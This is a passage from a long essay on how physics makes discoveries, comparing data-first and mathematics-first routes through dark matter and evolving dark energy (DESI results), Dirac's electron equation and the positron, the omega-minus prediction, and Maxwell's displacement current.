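Astronomers today face a choice like Le Verrier's. Stars far out in a spiral galaxy should orbit more slowly than stars closer in, because Newton's law gives v² = GM/r once most of the mass M lies inside the orbit. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and others found that the speeds hardly fall with distance. Most physicists conclude that each galaxy sits in a large halo of unseen dark matter.

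In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed changing Newton's law instead of adding dark matter. Below an acceleration a₀ of about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second per second, he replaced the Newtonian acceleration g with √(g·a₀). Setting v²/r equal to √(GM·a₀)/r gives v⁴ = GM·a₀. The distance r cancels, so the orbital speed v is the same at every distance and depends only on the visible mass M. Later measurements of faint, diffuse galaxies agreed with this formula, using the same a₀ for each. Dark matter models have to explain why halos would produce the same relation between speed and visible mass.

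Dark matter does much better on larger scales. In the Bullet Cluster, where two clusters of galaxies have collided, most of the ordinary matter is hot gas that piled up in the middle. The bending of light from galaxies behind the cluster shows that most of the mass lies to either side of the gas. Milgrom's formula also leaves clusters short of mass by about a factor of two, so even its supporters need some unseen matter there. But decades of searches have not detected a dark matter particle.

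### Dark energy that may be changing

Dark energy is the name for whatever makes the expansion of the universe speed up. In the standard model of cosmology it is a constant, Λ, which Einstein introduced in 1917, and its density never changes. Cosmologists describe other possibilities by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If w is constant, the density varies as a^(−3(1+w)), where a is the size of the universe compared with today. At w = −1 the density stays fixed, above −1 it thins out as space expands, and below −1 it grows. To let w itself change, they usually write

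w(a) = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a).

Today a is 1, so w₀ is the present value of w. In the distant past a was close to 0 and w was close to w₀ + wₐ. A cosmological constant has w₀ = −1 and wₐ = 0.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the hot early universe left pairs of galaxies slightly more likely to lie one particular distance apart, and the apparent size of that separation shows how far away the galaxies are. In *DESI DR2 Results II*, Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues (2025) used this method on more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. They found distances 1 to 2 per cent shorter than the standard cosmological model gives when its parameters come from the cosmic microwave background, the afterglow of the Big Bang.

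The standard model fits DESI's distances alone well if matter makes up 29.8 per cent of the universe, and it fits the microwave background if matter makes up 31.7 per cent. Fitting type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true brightness astronomers can estimate, requires still more matter, about 33 per cent in one recent sample. Only one of these figures can be right. Letting w change with time brings the three kinds of evidence into agreement. With supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, a separate project, the 2025 fit gave w₀ = −0.75 and wₐ = −0.86.

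Two extra parameters always improve a fit somewhat, so the test is whether the improvement is larger than luck would produce. Statisticians measure the misfit by χ², the sum of the squared errors, with each error in units of its expected size. If dark energy is constant, the chance that two extra parameters lower χ² by D or more is e^(−D/2). The 2025 fit lowered it by 21.0, which would happen by chance about 1 time in 36,000, equivalent to 4.2σ. DESI's data alone reached only 1.7σ. Physicists conventionally require 5σ, about 1 in 1.7 million, before they announce a discovery.

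The 2025 result has since weakened. *DESI DR2 Results IV* (Adame, Aguilar and colleagues, August 2026) added a sharper measurement from the light of distant quasars, which hydrogen gas partly absorbs on its way to us. This measurement covers a time when the universe was less than a third of its present size. The paper also used revised supernova samples and newer microwave data.

| Data combined with DESI | Abdul Karim and colleagues, 2025 | Adame and colleagues, 2026 |
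|---|---|---|
| Microwave background only | 3.1σ | 2.7σ |
| plus Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.8σ | 3.0σ |
| plus Union supernovae | 3.8σ | 3.5σ |
| plus Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 4.2σ | 3.2σ |

The largest fall in significance came from the supernovae. Their evidence depends on comparing nearby explosions with distant ones, often observed decades apart by different telescopes. In the 2025 data the two groups were out of line by about 0.03 magnitudes, or 1.4 per cent in distance, so a small calibration error matters a great deal. A team then recalibrated the Dark Energy Survey sample and corrected its treatment of dust. Camilleri, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Supernovae Unite* that this moved the result from supernovae alone by less than 0.2σ but lowered the combined significance by about 1σ. They merged two of the samples into one of 2,884 supernovae and found a significance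 of 3.3σ.

The 3.2σ preference for changing dark energy is weaker evidence than it sounds. In a Bayesian comparison, which asks how probable each model is given the data, a flexible model loses credit for allowing values of w₀ and wₐ that the data exclude. Camilleri and colleagues found only a weak advantage for changing dark energy on this measure. Lahav and Shah (2026), who both work on these surveys, put 3.2σ at odds of about five to one in *ΛCDM in a courtroom*, "not something you would bet the house on". They chose the old Scottish verdict of "Not Proven". But Catherine Heymans, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, told Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

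A subtler objection is that free electrons may have scattered more of the microwave background's light on its way to us than astronomers think. If so, the share of matter inferred from that light would be closer to DESI's lower value. According to Lahav and Shah, constant dark energy would be the better model if the optical depth, which measures this scattering, were above 0.07. The Planck satellite's measurements give 0.05 to 0.06, while analyses that leave out its large-scale polarisation data give about 0.08, with a large uncertainty. When Adame and colleagues left out those data, DESI and the microwave background agreed, but the share of matter was then too low to match the supernova measurements.

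The neutrino, Pauli's particle, provides an argument for the other side. Laboratory experiments show that the three kinds of neutrino have a combined mass of at least 0.059 electronvolts. If dark energy is constant, data from DESI and the microwave background together limit that mass to 0.0592 electronvolts, barely above the minimum. If dark energy can change over time, the limit rises to 0.128 or more. This could mean that dark energy does change, or that an error in one of the data sets distorts both results.

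Even if the effect is real, the fit doesn't explain it. The formula for w is a straight line in a, which cosmologists chose because it can imitate many theories. Abdul Karim and colleagues say that it does not arise directly from a physical theory, so it is a phenomenological law, like Balmer's. Taken literally, with the 2025 values, the formula has w crossing −1 when 1 − a = 0.25/0.86, or a = 0.71, a little over four billion years ago. Before then, dark energy would have grown denser as space expanded, which the simplest theories, with a single new field, do not allow.

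Theorists have offered more elaborate mechanisms. *Do DESI-DR2 BAO data imply a coupling of dark matter* (2026) fits an exchange between dark matter and dark energy, and when supernova data are included, the 95 per cent range for the strength of the exchange excludes zero. *The unified bound dark energy–bound dark matter model confronted with DESI DR2* (2026) tests a different theory on much the same data. Theorists can also change the law of gravity. Einstein's equations have the curvature of space on one side and the sources of that curvature on the other, and Lahav and Shah note that Λ can go on either side, as part of the law or as a substance.

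### What could have told the cases apart

In both 1846 and 1859, Le Verrier proposed unseen matter to explain an anomaly in a planet's orbit, and his first success made the second proposal look better than it was. Uranus's anomaly gave more information than Mercury's. Over many years of observations, Uranus had run ahead and then fallen behind, and the date of the change showed roughly where the unseen planet had been. Mercury's anomaly was a single steady number. A light body near Mercury, a heavier one closer to the Sun, a ring of dust or a different law of gravity would each have produced it.

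Vulcan would also have been easier to notice than Neptune. Neptune is faint and slow, and NASA notes that several astronomers, starting with Galileo in 1612, had recorded it without recognising it as a planet. Vulcan should have crossed the Sun regularly and been visible during eclipses. Le Verrier knew this in 1859, and it was a good reason to doubt that Vulcan existed. But a general rule of doubting proposed objects because no one has seen them would have counted against the neutrino for the 26 years before it was detected.

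An anomaly at the edge of the range where a law has been tested does not always mean that the law fails there. Newton's law of gravity did fail for Mercury, the planet deepest in the Sun's gravity. But Uranus was also at an edge, as the most distant planet known before Neptune was found in 1846, and Airy was wrong to suspect that the law failed there.

Around 1970, the philosopher Imre Lakatos argued that scientists can reasonably protect the core of a theory by adjusting the assumptions around it, as long as each adjustment predicts something new. He called a series of changes progressive if it makes new predictions and some of them come true, and degenerating if it only catches up with facts that others have found. Neptune passes this test easily. Pauli's neutrino also passes, because it predicted a sharp upper limit to the beta-decay spectrum and was eventually detected. Hall's exponent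 fails because it predicted a motion of the Moon that does not happen.

Lakatos's test can sort proposals only after the evidence comes in, and it sets no deadline for that evidence. In 1859 the proposed planet Vulcan was as respectable as Neptune had been, because the proposal predicted dated crossings of the Sun, and it failed only when people looked for them. Paul Feyerabend objected that if scientists may wait for a theory to recover, they are never obliged to give it up. Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover and that one can judge only with hindsight. He also gave no way of weighing rival theories that succeed in different areas, such as dark matter and Milgrom's law, each of which has made successful predictions where the other struggles.

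By this test, the case for changing dark energy is weak so far. Changing dark energy does not resolve the two other well-known disagreements in cosmology, over how fast the universe expands and how clumpy its matter is. The sharper quasar measurement of August 2026 agreed with constant dark energy and lay about 2σ from the value the changing model gave. This was only a partial test, because the fit had already used an earlier analysis of the same quasar light.

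Better tests are coming. *A Prediction for DESI Full-Shape* (2026) forecasts that if DESI's next analysis assumes constant dark energy, the share of matter it infers will rise with distance. If the assumption were correct, the share would be the same at every distance. The Euclid space telescope will release the data needed for cosmology in June 2027 (Aussel 2026, *Euclid First Data Release 1 (DR1)*). Lahav and Shah expect that DESI's remaining data will probably not reach 5σ, even combined with the microwave background, but that three years of supernovae from the Rubin Observatory in Chile probably would, if w₀ and wₐ stay at their current values.

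## How does extending the mathematics lead to new physics?

Astronomers proposed Neptune and Vulcan because a known planet's orbit did not match predictions. Dirac (1931), in *Quantised Singularities in the Electromagnetic Field*, recommended that theorists start from the equations, using all of pure mathematics to perfect and generalise the existing ones, and after each success look for something in nature that the new mathematics might describe. He expected the next changes in physics to be too large to reach "by direct attempts to formulate the experimental data in mathematical terms". His precedents were non-Euclidean geometry, which Einstein needed for gravity, and algebra in which a × b differs from b × a, which quantum mechanics uses. Both had earlier been pastimes for logicians.

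Dirac wrote this three years after publishing his equation for the electron, so he was partly describing what he thought he had been doing. How accurate that description is depends on the details of the equation.

### Why the energy had to appear to the first power

In relativity, a free particle's energy E, momentum p and mass m obey E² = p² + m², in units where the speed of light is 1. A particle with p = 3 and m = 4 has E = 5. Quantum mechanics describes the particle by a wave, ψ, and replaces E and p with operations on that wave. The operation for E measures how fast the wave changes in time, and the operation for p measures how fast it changes from place to place.

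Putting these operations directly into E² = p² + m² gives the Klein–Gordon equation, which several physicists found in 1926. It gave the wrong fine structure for hydrogen (the small splittings in its spectral lines). By late 1927 few physicists worried about this, because they expected the electron's spin to explain the discrepancy. *The Genesis of Dirac's Relativistic Theory of Electrons* (Kragh, 1981) recounts that Niels Bohr asked Dirac at a conference that October what he was working on. Dirac said he wanted a relativistic theory of the electron, and Bohr answered that Oskar Klein had already found one.

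Dirac objected to the E². To predict a wave from an equation in E², you need both its present shape and its present rate of change, just as you need both a ball's position and its speed to predict where it will be in a second. But in the general quantum mechanics that Dirac had just helped to build, the wave is the complete description, so the wave now must determine the wave later. That requires E to the first power. Dirac (1928) reasoned in *The Quantum Theory of the Electron* that the momentum must also appear to the first power, because relativity treats time and space alike.

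For motion along a line, he therefore needed E = αp + βm, with α and β chosen so that squaring gives back p² + m². Multiply it out, keeping track of the order:

(αp + βm)² = α²p² + β²m² + (αβ + βα)pm.

This works if α² = 1, β² = 1 and αβ + βα = 0. No ordinary numbers satisfy all three conditions, because the first two make α and β equal to 1 or −1, and then αβ + βα is 2 or −2. For example, with p = 3 and m = 4, the sum ±3 ± 4 can be ±7 or ±1 but not 5.

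Matrices can do it, because their product depends on the order. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and each entry of a product comes from multiplying a row of the first grid by a column of the second and adding up. Take these two, with a slash between the rows:

α = (0 1 / 1 0) and β = (1 0 / 0 −1).

The matrices α and β each square to (1 0 / 0 1), which acts as the number 1 among matrices. The products αβ = (0 −1 / 1 0) and βα = (0 1 / −1 0) add up to zero. So 3α + 4β is (4 3 / 3 −4), and its square is (25 0 / 0 25), which matches 3² + 4² = 25.

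Real space has three directions, so Dirac needed four matrices, α₁, α₂, α₃ and β. Each had to square to 1, and the product of any two had to change sign when their order was reversed, as in αβ = −βα. Wolfgang Pauli had already used three such two-by-two matrices to describe spin, but no fourth exists. Any two-by-two matrix is a combination of Pauli's three and the identity matrix, and only the zero matrix meets the sign condition with all three. Three-by-three matrices fail because of their determinants, numbers that multiply when the matrices do. The products αβ and βα therefore have the same determinant, but reversing the sign of a three-by-three matrix reverses the sign of its determinant. If αβ = −βα, the determinant of αβ must equal minus itself and so be zero, which is impossible when α and β each square to 1.

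Dirac was stuck for a while before he saw that he could go to four rows and columns, and he built the four matrices he needed out of Pauli's. (Kragh remarks that the algebraists in Göttingen or Hamburg could have told him the answer, since Rudolf Lipschitz had used the same algebra in 1884.) The equation is

Eψ = (α₁p₁ + α₂p₂ + α₃p₃ + βm)ψ.

A matrix with four columns can only act on a list of four numbers, so the electron's wave must have four parts at every point. Two parts were enough to describe spin, and no experiment in 1927 gave a reason to use four.

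### How spin and the magnetic strength follow

Spectroscopists had found twice as many energy levels in atoms as quantum mechanics gave for a point electron. In 1925 Samuel Goudsmit and George Uhlenbeck explained the doubling by supposing that the electron spins, with an angular momentum of half the quantum unit h/2π, and that it is also a small magnet. Its magnetic strength had to be twice what classical physics gives for a circling charge with the same angular momentum, which physicists write as g = 2. Pauli and Charles Darwin, a grandson of the naturalist, then added spin to the equations of quantum mechanics as an assumption.

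Dirac did not assume that the electron has spin when he derived his equation. He applied the equation to an electron moving around a centre of force, such as a nucleus. All directions are equivalent in this system, so the total angular momentum should stay constant. He found that the angular momentum of the electron's motion does not stay constant, but that its sum with a further amount does. Measured along any direction, this further amount is always plus or minus half of h/2π. The electron must therefore carry it as spin.

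The magnetism comes from squaring. Dirac squared his equation to compare it with the Klein–Gordon equation, and with no field present the two agree. Suppose there is a magnetic field of strength B. The momenta in two directions, p₁ and p₂, now behave like matrices, in that p₁p₂ and p₂p₁ differ by an amount proportional to B. With σ₁ and σ₂ for two of Pauli's matrices, which satisfy σ₂σ₁ = −σ₁σ₂, the square is

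(σ₁p₁ + σ₂p₂)² = p₁² + p₂² + σ₁σ₂(p₁p₂ − p₂p₁).

Without a field the last bracket is zero. With a field, it leaves an extra energy equal to that of a magnet of strength eh/4πm, where e is the electron's charge. A classical charge circling with angular momentum h/4π would have a strength of only eh/8πm, so g is 2. (Measurements now give about 2.0023. The excess comes from the electron's interaction with its own electromagnetic field, which the 1928 equation leaves out.)

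Darwin had described his programme as constructing equations empirically to represent the fine structure of hydrogen. This was data-first work on the same problem as Dirac's, in the same year. After seeing Dirac's paper, Darwin wrote that it showed "the great superiority of principle over the previous empirical method".

### What Dirac already knew

Kragh points out that in 1928 Dirac's equation did not explain any experimental result that earlier theories had not covered. The hydrogen energy levels Dirac published were only a first approximation, and they matched Darwin's. Darwin and Walter Gordon soon solved the equation exactly and recovered a formula that Arnold Sommerfeld had found in 1916. Dirac's achievement was to derive the electron's spin and magnetic strength without assuming either of them.

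How much this counts as a test depends on whether Dirac used spin to find the equation. Decades later he said that he hadn't considered spin at all and was greatly surprised when it appeared, but Kragh found no letters or drafts to check this against. Dirac's lecture notes from the autumn of 1927 cover Pauli's theory of spin in detail. Pauli's matrices also showed him how to turn the square root of p₁² + p₂² + p₃² into a sum of linear terms, and he needed to do the same with four squares. Werner Heisenberg was sure that Pauli's paper had led Dirac to the discovery.

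Kragh concludes that Dirac was not trying to explain spin but that knowing the matrices helped him, and this seems right. If so, the facts about spin are still a fair test of the equation, though a weaker one than if he had not known them.

Other physicists were close behind. Pascual Jordan and Eugene Wigner were working on the problem in Göttingen, and Jordan later said he could not forgive himself for missing the point about the first power. Hendrik Kramers in Utrecht apparently reached an equivalent equation by adding spin to the Klein–Gordon equation, so a route that started from the measured spin probably led to the same law only a little later.

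### The solutions nobody wanted

The matrix 3α + 4β squares to 25, so the energy it stands for can be 5 or −5. Every relativistic theory has these negative energies. In classical physics you can discard them, as you would the negative root when calculating the length of a ladder, because nothing moves between positive and negative energies. In quantum mechanics a disturbance can cause an electron to jump to a negative energy, and it could then keep falling, giving out radiation as it went.

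Dirac knew about the problem of negative-energy solutions in 1928 but put it off. He wrote that his paper would deal with only one of the two difficulties in the old theory, and that half the solutions "must be rejected". But the formula Klein and Yoshio Nishina derived from his equation for the scattering of X-rays and gamma rays by electrons depended on the negative energies as well as the positive ones. *Diagnosing disagreements* (Creţu, 2020) describes how Bohr took this as another sign that energy might not be conserved, an idea he was also applying to beta decay. Dirac replied that he would sooner give up the idea that matter is made of separate atoms and electrons than give up energy conservation.

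His own answer, early in 1930, used Pauli's exclusion principle, the rule that no two electrons can occupy the same state. If electrons already fill nearly all the negative-energy states, an ordinary electron can't fall into them. The filled states go unnoticed because they are the same everywhere and at all times, but an empty one would be noticeable. Removing an electron with energy −5 and charge −1 raises the total energy by 5 and the total charge by 1, so the hole it leaves looks like a particle with positive energy and positive charge.

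The proton was the only positive particle known, and Dirac said that the holes were protons. He liked the idea because all matter would then come from one fundamental thing, and he called this "the dream of philosophers", according to the encyclopedia entry *Dirac, Paul*. But Hermann Weyl showed that a hole must have the same mass as an electron, and a proton is about 1,836 times as heavy. Igor Tamm, Robert Oppenheimer and Dirac also calculated that, if the holes were protons, electrons would fall into them and vanish far too quickly for ordinary matter to last.

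In the 1931 paper in which he also argued that isolated magnetic poles could exist, Dirac stopped identifying the holes with protons. Following Oppenheimer, he took all the negative-energy states to be full. A hole would be "a new kind of particle, unknown to experimental physics", with the mass of an electron and the opposite charge. He called it the anti-electron, and added that protons presumably have their own anti-protons. He did not expect to find anti-electrons in nature, because they would soon meet electrons and annihilate. But two gamma rays of at least half a million electronvolts each could create an anti-electron and an electron, since the mass of each particle is equivalent to 0.511 million electronvolts.

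### Anderson's tracks

In the same passage, Dirac wrote that the chance of making a pair in this way with the gamma rays then available was negligible, which gave experimenters a reason not to try. Farmelo (2009), in *Paul Dirac, a man apart*, calls the prediction a comment made almost in passing and finds no evidence that Dirac ever urged anyone to look.

Robert Millikan, who ran the laboratory at Caltech, had asked Carl Anderson to measure the energies of the electrons in cosmic rays. Anderson used a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which a charged particle leaves a trail of droplets, inside a powerful magnet that bent the trails. To his surprise, about half of them bent in the direction expected of positive particles. Some clearly came from protons, but most of the slow positive particles left trails too thin for protons.

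Anderson's recollections, *Unraveling the Particle Content of Cosmic Rays*, describe the argument that followed. A trail does not show which way the particle was going, and a negative particle moving up bends like a positive one moving down. Anderson first took the light ones for electrons moving upwards. Millikan insisted that cosmic rays come down, so they had to be protons. To settle it, Anderson put a lead plate across the middle of the chamber. A particle loses energy in lead and bends more sharply afterwards, so the sharper curve marks the side where it came out. On 2 August 1932 he photographed a light particle that had crossed the plate, and it was positive. (It was also travelling upwards, which Millikan had said almost never happened.)

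Anderson (1933), in *The Positive Electron*, reported 15 tracks of positively charged particles in 1,300 photographs. From the curvature and thickness of the tracks, he could conclude only that the particles' mass was less than twenty times the electron's. He called them positrons.

Dirac predicted the positron in print eleven months before Anderson photographed it, and Creţu finds physicists, historians and philosophers unanimous that he did. It is less clear that the prediction influenced the discovery. Anderson knew of Dirac's theory, as nearly all physicists did, but wrote almost fifty years later that it "played no part whatsoever" and that the discovery was "wholly accidental". On another occasion he told an interviewer that he didn't know whether Dirac's work had affected his, as the encyclopedia entry *Anderson, Carl David* reports. The evidence from the time supports his written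 account. Millikan had asked for the apparatus before Dirac proposed the anti-electron, and Anderson first argued that his tracks were ordinary electrons moving in the opposite direction, which he would hardly have done if he had been looking for positive electrons. According to Farmelo, Anderson's first report, in 1932, did not mention Dirac.

Dirac's hole theory did not make physicists quicker to accept the anti-electron. Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini, in Cambridge, confirmed Anderson's result early in 1933 and connected it with Dirac's holes. Bohr dismissed their photographs, and Pauli told Dirac that he would not believe in the holes even if the anti-electron existed. Physicists generally accepted the particle only at the Solvay conference in October 1933. Creţu argues that Bohr and Pauli were not being dogmatic, since both had been willing to consider drastic changes elsewhere.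 They were concerned with other puzzles, which the holes did not help solve.

The negative-energy solutions alone did not predict the positron, because Dirac also had to suppose that electrons fill them. Pashby (2012) observes in *Dirac's Prediction of the Positron* that the theory that later replaced Dirac's has no such sea of electrons. Dirac therefore reached a correct prediction through a picture that physicists have since dropped. Similarly, Kepler's mistaken idea that the Sun moves the planets magnetically helped him find his laws of planetary motion.

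### Was it beauty?

Dirac came to believe that beautiful mathematics leads physicists to true laws. In a lecture in Edinburgh in 1939, he said that beauty can't be defined in mathematics any more than in art, but that people who study mathematics usually recognise it easily. In 1963 he wrote that beautiful equations matter more than agreement with experiment. Drawing on Dirac's archive, the historian Wright argues that beauty helped shape his theories of the electron and the holes, along with the demand for consistency and criticism from Dirac's correspondents.

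In the 1928 paper, Dirac asked for the simplest equation that satisfied relativity and the general rules of quantum mechanics, and Wright agrees that Dirac did not equate simplicity with beauty. Kragh gives the requirements of relativity and quantum mechanics nearly all the credit. His account also explains why Dirac rejected the Klein–Gordon equation, which an appeal to beauty does not. Many theorists found that equation attractive because it was compact and symmetrical, but it broke one of the general rules of quantum mechanics.

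Dirac's sense of beauty also misled him. He thought it was a most beautiful idea that holes were protons, but it was false. Around 1950, younger physicists rebuilt the quantum theory of electrons and light. The new theory agreed superbly with experiment, but Dirac told one of them that he might have believed it if it had not been "so ugly". He did not always trust beauty over data, though. He said he had published only an approximate solution for hydrogen because he was afraid that the exact one would come out wrong. Kragh suspects that he was more afraid of someone else publishing first.

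In 1934 Pauli and Victor Weisskopf showed that the Klein–Gordon equation is sound for particles without spin if you read it as describing a field rather than the wave of a single particle. Dirac's demand for the first power of E was therefore too strict as a general rule, and it worked because the electron has spin. In 1967 Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond rewrote the ordinary, non-relativistic equation for a particle in first-power form and again got spin one half and g = 2. The spin therefore seems to come more from the first-power form of the equation than from relativity. The negative energies, and with them the positron, do come from relativity.

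### The omega-minus

Dirac's requirements left him almost no choice of equation. More often, physicists can extend the mathematics in several ways and need some other basis for choosing among them. Particle physicists were in this position around 1960, when experiments had revealed dozens of particles that interact through the strong force, which binds nuclei.

Physicists already had a partial symmetry. The strong force treats protons and neutrons alike, so its laws stay the same if you mix the two in any proportion. This set of mixings is called SU(2). Physicists also knew of strangeness, a whole number that the strong force never changes and that the weak force, which causes beta decay, changes by one unit at a time. Murray Gell-Mann in California and Yuval Ne'eman in London looked for a larger symmetry that would include both SU(2) and strangeness. The mathematical classification of symmetries,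 complete since the 1890s, contained only a handful of candidates with the two conserved quantities they needed, strangeness and one from SU(2).

In 1961 both men settled on SU(3), which mixes three basic objects instead of two. It allows only families of certain sizes, among them 1, 3, 8, 10 and 27. They put the proton, the neutron and their six nearest relatives in a family of eight. Shoichi Sakata's followers in Japan had already tried SU(3) with the proton, the neutron and the lambda particle as a family of three, which left the other five outside it. SU(3) allows both arrangements, so physicists had to choose between them by looking at the observed particles.

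If the symmetry were perfect, every member of a family would have the same mass, and they don't. Gell-Mann, and then Susumu Okubo, assumed that whatever spoils it does so in about the simplest possible way, which gives

mass = a + bY + c[I(I + 1) − Y²/4].

Here a, b and c are free parameters. For the particles in question Y is the strangeness plus one, and I is a number such that 2I + 1 particles share the same strangeness and nearly the same mass. In the family of ten, I is always 1 + Y/2. Put that in, and the bracket becomes

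(1 + Y/2)(2 + Y/2) − Y²/4 = 2 + 3Y/2.

The Y² has cancelled, so the mass changes by the same amount at each step in Y.

At a conference at CERN in the summer of 1962, experimenters reported a new group of particles called xi-star, which brought the known candidates for the family of ten particles to nine.

| Group | Strangeness | Particles | Mass in 1962 (million electronvolts) | Mass now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
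| Delta | 0 | 4 | 1,238 | 1,232 |
| Sigma-star | −1 | 3 | 1,385 | 1,385 |
| Xi-star | −2 | 2 | about 1,530 | 1,533 |
| Omega | −3 | 1 | predicted: 1,685 | 1,672 |

The sigma-star is 147 MeV heavier than the delta. Adding another 147 MeV gives 1,532 MeV for the xi-star, which is where experiments found it. Adding the same amount again gives about 1,680 MeV for the missing tenth member. At the conference, Gell-Mann named this particle the omega-minus and predicted a mass of 1,685 MeV, which differs from 1,680 by much less than the uncertainty in the masses he had to work with. Ne'eman had reached the same conclusion.

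The same nine particles would also have fitted into a family of 27, but that family has members with strangeness +1. Gerson and Sulamith Goldhaber had looked for such particles and found none, which ruled out the family of 27.

The omega-minus was predicted to have a charge of −1 and a strangeness of −3. The lightest pair of particles into which the strong force could break it, a xi and a kaon, has a combined mass of about 1,810 MeV/c², which is more than the omega's own mass. The omega could therefore decay only through the weak force, so it should live for about 10⁻¹⁰ seconds, long enough to leave a visible track of a centimetre or more. Its nine relatives last only about 10⁻²³ seconds.

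To look for the omega-minus particle, a team at Brookhaven fired kaons into a tank of liquid hydrogen and took some 100,000 photographs. Early in 1964 they found one showing a negative particle that travelled a short distance and then decayed through a chain of other particles, as the theory required. They measured its mass as 1,686 ± 12 MeV/c². Anderson had found the positron by accident while measuring something else, whereas the Brookhaven team knew their particle's charge, mass and likely decays before they took a photograph.

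By the definition used here, this was mathematics-first, because the form of the theory came from an existing mathematical structure and the new particle came afterwards. But observations entered much earlier than they did in Dirac's case. Gell-Mann and Ne'eman chose SU(3) and the family of eight because the known particles fitted, not because a conflict between principles required SU(3). They also needed two of the masses in the family of ten to fix the formula's starting point and step size. Xi-star was then a real test, because nothing about it had gone into the formula, and omega-minus was a second one.

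The interpretation came last, as Dirac had said it would. In 1964 Gell-Mann and George Zweig independently proposed that the three basic things in SU(3) are constituents of the particles, now called up, down and strange quarks. Each step down the table, from the delta with no strange quarks to the omega-minus with three, replaces a lighter quark with a strange one and adds about 150 million electronvolts, which explains the equal steps in mass. The quark interpretation also makes the symmetry look less fundamental than it did in 1962, because the symmetry holds even roughly only when the quarks involved have small masses. The fourth quark, charm, is more than ten times as heavy as the strange quark, and the larger symmetry that includes it is a poor guide to masses.

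## Were Maxwell's and Einstein's theories found through mathematics?

Gell-Mann and Ne'eman chose their symmetry to suit particles that experimenters had already seen, so their prediction of the omega-minus relied on data as well as mathematics. James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and Einstein's general relativity have a stronger reputation for having been found through mathematics. In a 1933 lecture at Oxford, Einstein said that anyone who asked for the simplest laws of the right mathematical kind would arrive at both. Historians can check this reputation against papers and letters that both men left from the years of the work, and against a notebook of Einstein's.

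### The textbook story about Maxwell

By 1860 physicists had a law, due to André-Marie Ampère, that relates an electric current to the magnetic field around it. In modern notation it is

curl B = μ₀J,

where B is the magnetic field, J is the current per unit area, μ₀ is a constant, and the curl of a field measures how strongly it circulates around each point.

Ampère's law fails where charge builds up. When a battery charges two metal plates separated by a gap, current flows in the wire, but no charge crosses the gap. An imaginary film can stretch across a loop around the wire, like the soap film on a bubble wand. If the film is flat, the wire pierces it, and the law gives a magnetic field around the loop. If the film bulges out so that it passes between the plates, no current passes through it, and the law gives no field. The loop is the same in both cases, so the law contradicts itself.

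An extra term repairs it:

curl B = μ₀(J + ε₀∂E/∂t).

Here ∂E/∂t is the rate at which the electric field E changes, and ε₀ is the constant that sets the strength of the force between charges. The field between the plates grows as they charge, and the new term there, called the displacement current, adds up to exactly the current in the wire. MathPages' *Maxwell's Displacement and Einstein's Trace* gives the general argument. A curl always has zero divergence, meaning that as much of it flows into any small region as flows out, so the right-hand side must have zero divergence too. If charge is conserved and Coulomb's law holds, J + ε₀∂E/∂t meets this condition everywhere, while J alone fails it wherever charge is building up.

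Siegel (1992), in *The introduction of the displacement current*, remarks that many thousands of students learn each year that Maxwell added this term on theoretical grounds. If he had started from the contradiction between Ampère's law and the conservation of charge, this would be a clear case of mathematics-first discovery.

Consistency alone would not have led Maxwell to this particular term, because it fixes only the term's divergence. Any field with zero divergence could be added as well. *An Alternative to Maxwell's Displacement Current* (2014) sets out a different term that conserves charge just as well, though it links events at separate places at the same instant. Siegel knew of no discussion of such alternatives by Maxwell or his contemporaries.

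### The machine of 1861 and 1862

Maxwell introduced the term as part of an imagined mechanical model in a series of papers, "On Physical Lines of Force". Michael Faraday had pictured magnetism as lines of force and had found that a magnetic field rotates the polarisation of light. William Thomson took this as evidence that magnetism is a kind of rotation. Maxwell therefore imagined space filled with tiny spinning cells, or vortices, with their axes along the lines of force and a faster spin where the magnetic field was stronger. Neighbouring cells turning the same way would rub against each other, so he put small particles between them, like the idle wheels that let two gears turn in the same direction.

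The idle wheels played the part of electricity. In a metal they could move from cell to cell, and that movement was an electric current. In an insulator, or in empty space, they could not leave their cells. A push on them only distorted the cells, which were elastic, and this distortion was the electric field. While the distortion was changing, the wheels shifted slightly, and Maxwell counted the shift as a current. (The wheels were not early electrons. They carried no charge themselves, and a charged body was just one with a surplus of wheels at its surface.)

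Transverse waves in an elastic medium travel at the square root of the ratio of its stiffness to its density. In Maxwell's model, the stiffness of the cells sets the strength of electric forces and their density sets the strength of magnetic forces, so he could calculate the wave speed from laboratory measurements. Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch had compared two units of charge, one defined by the force between charges and the other by the force between currents. The ratio of the two units is a speed, which they measured as 310,740,000 metres per second.

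The predicted speed of Maxwell's waves was close to the measured speed of light. Longair (2015), in *'…a paper …I hold to be great guns'*, reports that in letters to Faraday and Thomson in 1861 Maxwell said the two agreed to about 1 per cent, using Hippolyte Fizeau's value for the speed of light. "We can scarcely avoid the inference", Maxwell wrote, that light consists of waves in the medium that causes electricity and magnetism. In 1865 he used a newer measurement by Léon Foucault, 298,000,000 metres per second, and the gap widened to 4 per cent.

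The model did not really predict this speed. Chalmers (2001), in *Maxwell, Mechanism, and the Nature of Electricity*, points out that the stiffness depended on fine details that Maxwell was fairly free to choose, so at most the model gave the speed of light to within a factor of two or so. Siegel showed that Maxwell chose one of these details because he thought it would make the wave speed equal to the ratio of the units. Maxwell also made a mistake, which Pierre Duhem noticed in 1902, and without it his answer would have been off by a factor of about 1.4. The measured agreement between the ratio and the speed of light badly needed explaining, but a model this adjustable is weak evidence for any particular explanation.

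Chalmers, following the historian Joan Bromberg, notes that Maxwell's displacement current of 1862 did not produce a magnetic field in the way an electromagnetic wave requires. Maxwell had a mechanical wave of the right speed but no account of how electric and magnetic fields could keep it going.

### Did the machine matter?

Historians largely agree on what Maxwell's papers contain but disagree about the role his mechanical model played in his work. *Kirchhoff's Forgotten Contributions to Electromagnetism* (2025) quotes Bromberg as saying that Maxwell wanted "a numerical value for the elasticity" of the medium. Bromberg denies that Maxwell was trying to rescue the conservation of charge or make the equations more symmetrical.

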